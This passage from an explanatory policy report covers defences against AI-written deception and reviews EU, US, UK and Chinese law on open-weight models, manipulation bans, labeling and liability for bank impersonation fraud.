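The text lost about half its effect in eight days but still offered some protection after a month. A second reading seemed to help, though the difference between one reading and two was not quite significant. Replaying a version of the game had no significant effect at 29 days. The remaining experiments tested a short video about misleading emotional language, and its effect could also last a month.

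People's memory of the inoculation predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. This suggests that short, repeated reminders would work better than a single long course. A bank, for example, could send customers a brief example of a current scam every few weeks. However, inoculation that works against climate misinformation may not work against a caller demanding money.

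The video teaches people to notice emotional manipulation, but a calm, official-sounding message can mislead without it. People who learn to associate deception with exclamation marks may even trust such a message more. A course on false certainty would have to teach that a confident tone is weak evidence. Researchers should also test the course on true messages, because people could learn to distrust everything that sounds sure.

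### Checking claims and showing doubt

Claim-checking software can also help people as they read. It picks out the factual statements in a text, searches for evidence and reports which statements the evidence supports or contradicts. Because it checks the factual content, removing a hedge or adding a professional tone should make little difference to the results.

A claim checker's results depend on the sources it finds. On subjects with little mainstream coverage, chatbots have often repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites, and a claim checker that searches the same pages could confirm a falsehood. When it finds only such pages, it should report that it found no reliable evidence, which does not mean the claim is false.

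To restore the doubt that a misuser has removed, a related tool could question a separate model repeatedly, as Ji and colleagues did, and show the reader how much the answers vary. Wide variation would show that the evidence is weak even if the text says "definitely". But consistent answers can still be wrong, and inaccurate warnings could do harm, as badly placed hedges did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

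Neither tool can check private facts. If a message says that a customer's bank account is locked, a web search won't show whether this is true. The customer has to ask the bank, using a phone number that did not come from the message.

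## Law and policy on open models and deceptive uses

Suppose a group abroad downloads a small open-weight model, alters it to sound certain, and uses it to write to a bank's customers in the bank's name. The group warns customers that criminals are emptying their accounts and gives them the details of a "safe" account, and one customer moves her savings there.

The group has committed fraud under the law of nearly every country, with or without AI. Laws on AI and payments matter here mainly because they can place duties on parties that are easier to find than the group, such as the model's developer, the site that offered the download and the banks that moved the money.

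### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
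3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The bank messages probably meet all four. The ban covers using a system, so it applies to the group as well as to developers. Financial loss counts as harm, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot that poses as a friend or relative to commit a scam.

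An overconfident tone would rarely break this rule by itself, because the ban excludes lawful persuasion and the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. But the guidelines also draw on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. A chatbot that described a risky investment as a sure thing could fall under the ban if customers lost their savings.

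The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. To impose a fine, a regulator has to show that an AI system used the deceptive technique and that the technique plausibly led to the harm. A fraud prosecutor doesn't have to prove that AI was involved. In the bank case, the ban therefore adds a burden of proof and a fine that the group will not pay. It is more useful against a company that openly sells a deceptive chatbot and has a business to lose.

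### Marking and labeling AI text

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. Deployers, the people and organizations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

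These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, except that the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. That period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

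According to Mondaq, one exception lets providers leave output unmarked when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's text or its meaning. This clearly covers spelling correction, but arguably not a change of tone that turns "the museum might close at five" into "the museum closes at five", because removing "might" makes the claim stronger.

The duty to label text doesn't cover the bank messages, because the group sends them privately rather than publishing them to inform the public. It would cover many articles on a fake news site such as CopyCop's, unless the operators could rely on the exception for human review. The Act also applies to businesses outside the EU if their AI output reaches users there, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But criminals can leave out labels and watermarks.

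### Lighter duties for open models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers of open-source models are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

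To qualify for the open source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the license must let people use, modify and distribute the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a license does not qualify if it allows only research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses have included such a limit, at 700 million monthly users.

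The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks, even if the weights are open. The developer can't avoid this classification by citing the model's safeguards.

A standard estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

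Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7 × 10²³ calculations for training. That is above the Commission's guideline of 10²³ for a general-purpose model but only about one-fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The small models that are easiest to run privately therefore get the lightest rules. Compute is also a poor measure of persuasiveness, since a reward model made Llama 3.1 8B at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the largest models.

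The group in the example would not take on the developer's duties by altering the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is equivalent to training on about 5 trillion tokens. A thousand 500-token letters contain 500,000 tokens, about a ten-millionth of that amount, and steering doesn't train the weights. The site that hosts the download is not responsible as a provider either, because the Commission assigns that role to the developer who uploaded the model.

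### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with these rules by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must work out how each risk could arise and use those scenarios to plan their safeguards.

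The code describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence over large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An election disinformation campaign fits that description better than a theft from one bank customer, although a fraud aimed at millions of people might also qualify.

The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include several companies that release open weights, such as Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which develops Llama, announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi) are not on the list. These four companies must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show compliance in some other way. For models released before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

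### The United States

The US wire fraud statute covers the bank fraud, although it doesn't mention AI. It applies to anyone who uses electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to obtain money by deception. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the scheme affects a financial institution. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, so a developer who merely published a model that criminals later used would not be guilty.

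A Federal Trade Commission rule in effect since April 2024 prohibits impersonating a business or government agency and lets the commission seek refunds and civil penalties. The rule as adopted did not cover companies that supply the tools for impersonation. The commission proposed extending it to suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their product this way. Even that wording would be hard to apply to a developer whose model anyone can download anonymously.

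Federal law generally requires a bank to refund a transfer that a thief makes with stolen login details, but not one that the customer makes herself. If a fraudster talks her into sending the money, she may therefore lose all of it.

Federal policy on open weights has been permissive. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The testing framework that the White House showed companies in August leaves out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and submission is voluntary. People familiar with it said open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. Because the framework focuses on cyber capabilities, a model could be unusually persuasive without qualifying for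 a test.

Chinese models face more restrictions, but no general ban. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that as of October the US government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. US measures included bans on government purchases, but these don't stop a criminal from downloading a model.

Two California laws are more relevant. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts theft by false pretense among these risks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A bank scam run by people would not qualify. The AI Transparency Act requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and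 audio, but not text. From January 2027, it will also bar download sites from knowingly offering systems that do not add them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has gone further than the US in making banks compensate fraud victims. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme does not cover payments to accounts abroad.

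The customer in the example would probably be reimbursed if the "safe" account was in the UK. She would not have to identify the group, and nobody would have to establish which model wrote the message.

A separate offense of failing to prevent fraud has applied to large organizations since September 2025. An organization is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offense could apply to a lender whose sales staff used a chatbot to mislead borrowers. It doesn't apply to a bank that criminals impersonate, because the criminals are not its associates.

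The Online Safety Act requires social networks and other services to assess and reduce the risk of fraud by their users. It exempts email and ordinary text messages, which the group could use instead to reach bank customers.

### China

Since September 1, 2025, China has required online services to label AI-generated content. Chatbots and writing tools must attach a visible label to their text, and files must carry a hidden one that identifies the service. Social platforms must look for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. The rules also prohibit people from maliciously removing or forging labels.

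A user can ask for text without the visible label if the service explains that the user is then responsible for labeling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can use that record as a lead if the user commits fraud through a hosted service.

China's labeling rules apply to services, not to model weights. Alibaba must label what its public chatbot writes in China, but someone abroad who runs a downloaded copy of Qwen isn't using a Chinese service and leaves no record in China. The rules therefore offer little protection to foreign victims, even when the fraudster uses a Chinese model.

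### Who could be held responsible

The table applies the main rules to the bank fraud.

| Rule | Who is liable | Who can be reached | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud law | The group, and anyone who knowingly moved its money | Often only local account holders; the group if another country arrests or extradites its members | Who sent the messages, their intent and a link to the payment |
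| EU ban on manipulation | The group, as the system's user | Nobody, unless members or assets are in the EU | Use of an AI system, a deceptive technique and a plausible link to significant harm |
| EU duties for systemic risk | The developer, if the model is large enough | Developers with business in the EU | Failure to assess or reduce the model's risks |
| UK reimbursement | Both banks | Both banks | Payment records and signs that the customer was deceived |
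| China's labeling rules | Services offered in China | Nobody in this case | Not applicable |

The group's control of tone hardly matters to any of these tests. A message in the bank's name is a false representation whether it says the account "may be" or "is definitely" at risk. Files on a seized computer showing that someone adjusted a model to sound like the bank could help prove intent, but a list of victims and stolen payments would usually prove it more easily.

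### Restricting release

A government could require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights, or forbid the release of some models. The main argument for this is that a release can't be reversed. Controls on release are also the only ones that don't depend on catching misusers afterward.

Open weights support calibration research and let organizations keep confidential records in-house. They also let companies and public bodies avoid depending on a few suppliers, and let outsiders test models for bias, hidden behavior or exaggerated claims without the developer's permission.

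American companies have focused mainly on competition. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that limits would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signers have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Meta develops some of them. But their practical point is sound because, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and an American rule would not remove them.

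Debates about release often turn on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose fraudsters using existing models would steal $100 million, and a new model would raise this to $103 million. The new model's marginal risk is the extra $3 million, and restricting it would be justified only if preventing that loss were worth the cost of the restriction. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting the models immediately.

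The marginal risk from tone control in another ordinary model looks small, because users can already make existing models sound certain or official with a written instruction.

The idea has a weakness because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised losses by 3%, each would seem nearly harmless, but together they would raise losses by 34%. Small increases are also hard to measure, since a persuasion test may need thousands of participants to detect a difference of two points. Regulators should therefore compare new models with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest release.

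(Developers also use "marginal risk" in another sense. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes clauses that would let a company consider releasing a riskier model because its competitors had done so. The EU's AI Office said that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances.)

Export controls could restrict the release of open-weight models without a domestic ban. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints. For example, a government can control the sale of advanced chips, but not a file that thousands of people have already copied.

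A less drastic option is to require safeguards as a condition of release. In the EU, since December 2, 2026, providers may not market a system that foreseeably produces intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. If people get around those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. A similar rule for fraud would be harder to write because a letter about a blocked account is legitimate when the bank sends it, whereas an intimate image made without consent is harmful whoever makes it.

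The evidence on tone doesn't justify restricting ordinary open models. The case for restriction would be much stronger if tests showed that a model was far more persuasive than anything available. Temporarily delaying its release would then make sense even if other countries did not do the same, because banks and platforms would have time to prepare.

### Duties on model hosts

The word "host" covers two different businesses. A repository offers weights for download, while a computing company runs models for its customers.

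Repositories could remove models that their uploaders advertise for fraud. This would barely affect honest users and might deter people who lack the skill to alter a model themselves. But many modified models have both good and bad uses, and copies of removed models would remain on other sites and on users' computers. Requiring repositories to judge how every model might be misused would probably lead them to remove many harmless ones.

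Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to help because they have a continuing relationship with the customer. They could verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts, keep basic records for a limited time and hand them over if a court orders it. The investigators of CopyCop had no such records to request.

Reading every customer's prompts would be much more intrusive, and would remove the privacy that leads a clinic to choose an open model. Identity checks would miss the group in the example, which can run its small model on a gaming computer, but would matter more for operators who rent the largest models.

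### Liability for platforms and banks

Making banks repay fraud losses gives them a reason to stop frauds that would otherwise cost only their customers. Suppose one in every 1,000 new accounts receives £10,000 in stolen money, an average of £10 per account, and a check costing £2 per account would stop 60% of it. The check saves the receiving bank nothing if the bank owes no repayment. If the bank must repay half, it expects to lose £5 per account without the check. The check reduces that loss by £3, for a net gain of £1 per account.

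This approach also compensates victims without waiting for an arrest. Customers may become careless if they expect a refund, so the UK scheme allows a deduction and excludes cases of gross negligence. A more serious problem is that banks may delay legitimate payments or refuse accounts to people who seem risky. Fraudsters can also direct victims to accounts abroad.

Banks see the fraud only at the end, and if they bear the whole cost, platforms have little reason to remove the fake profile or advertisement that started it. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But in November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and that platforms should repay the banks if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. These rules will apply only after a transition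 period.

Holding platforms liable for deception they know about is easier to defend than holding them liable for every false message. A platform can act on a report that an account is impersonating a bank, but it can't verify every confident sentence its users write. Liability based on knowledge works badly for disinformation, because there is no stolen money to repay and a platform that feared liability might remove legitimate political speech.

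### Enforcement against the deception itself

Governments can also concentrate on catching fraudsters and taking their money. This requires no new restrictions on models and leaves honest users alone. Existing law covers fraud committed with steering, a prompt or no AI at all, so it won't become outdated when the methods change.

Enforcing the law against people abroad is difficult. A foreign government may lack the means to arrest them, or may protect them, as Russia has done with John Mark Dougan's network. Many victims lose too little to justify an international investigation, although the same group may be responsible for thousands of small losses.

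Authorities can sometimes act against large scam operations. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group with wire fraud conspiracy over scam compounds that used forced labor, and sought the forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin. He was still at large, but the government had control of the bitcoin. Chinese and Myanmar authorities have also returned tens of thousands of scam suspects to China. Many compound workers are trafficking victims, however, so a high number of arrests doesn't necessarily mean the organizers have been caught.

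The best response to the bank fraud combines reimbursement by banks, liability for platforms that ignore reports, and investigations that trace the money. Identity checks at computing companies would help in some cases at modest cost. Disinformation is harder to address because a false political claim is often lawful, even when stated with complete certainty. Governments can still act against forged documents, impersonation of real news outlets and secret payments from foreign intelligence services without requiring courts to decide how confident a text may sound.
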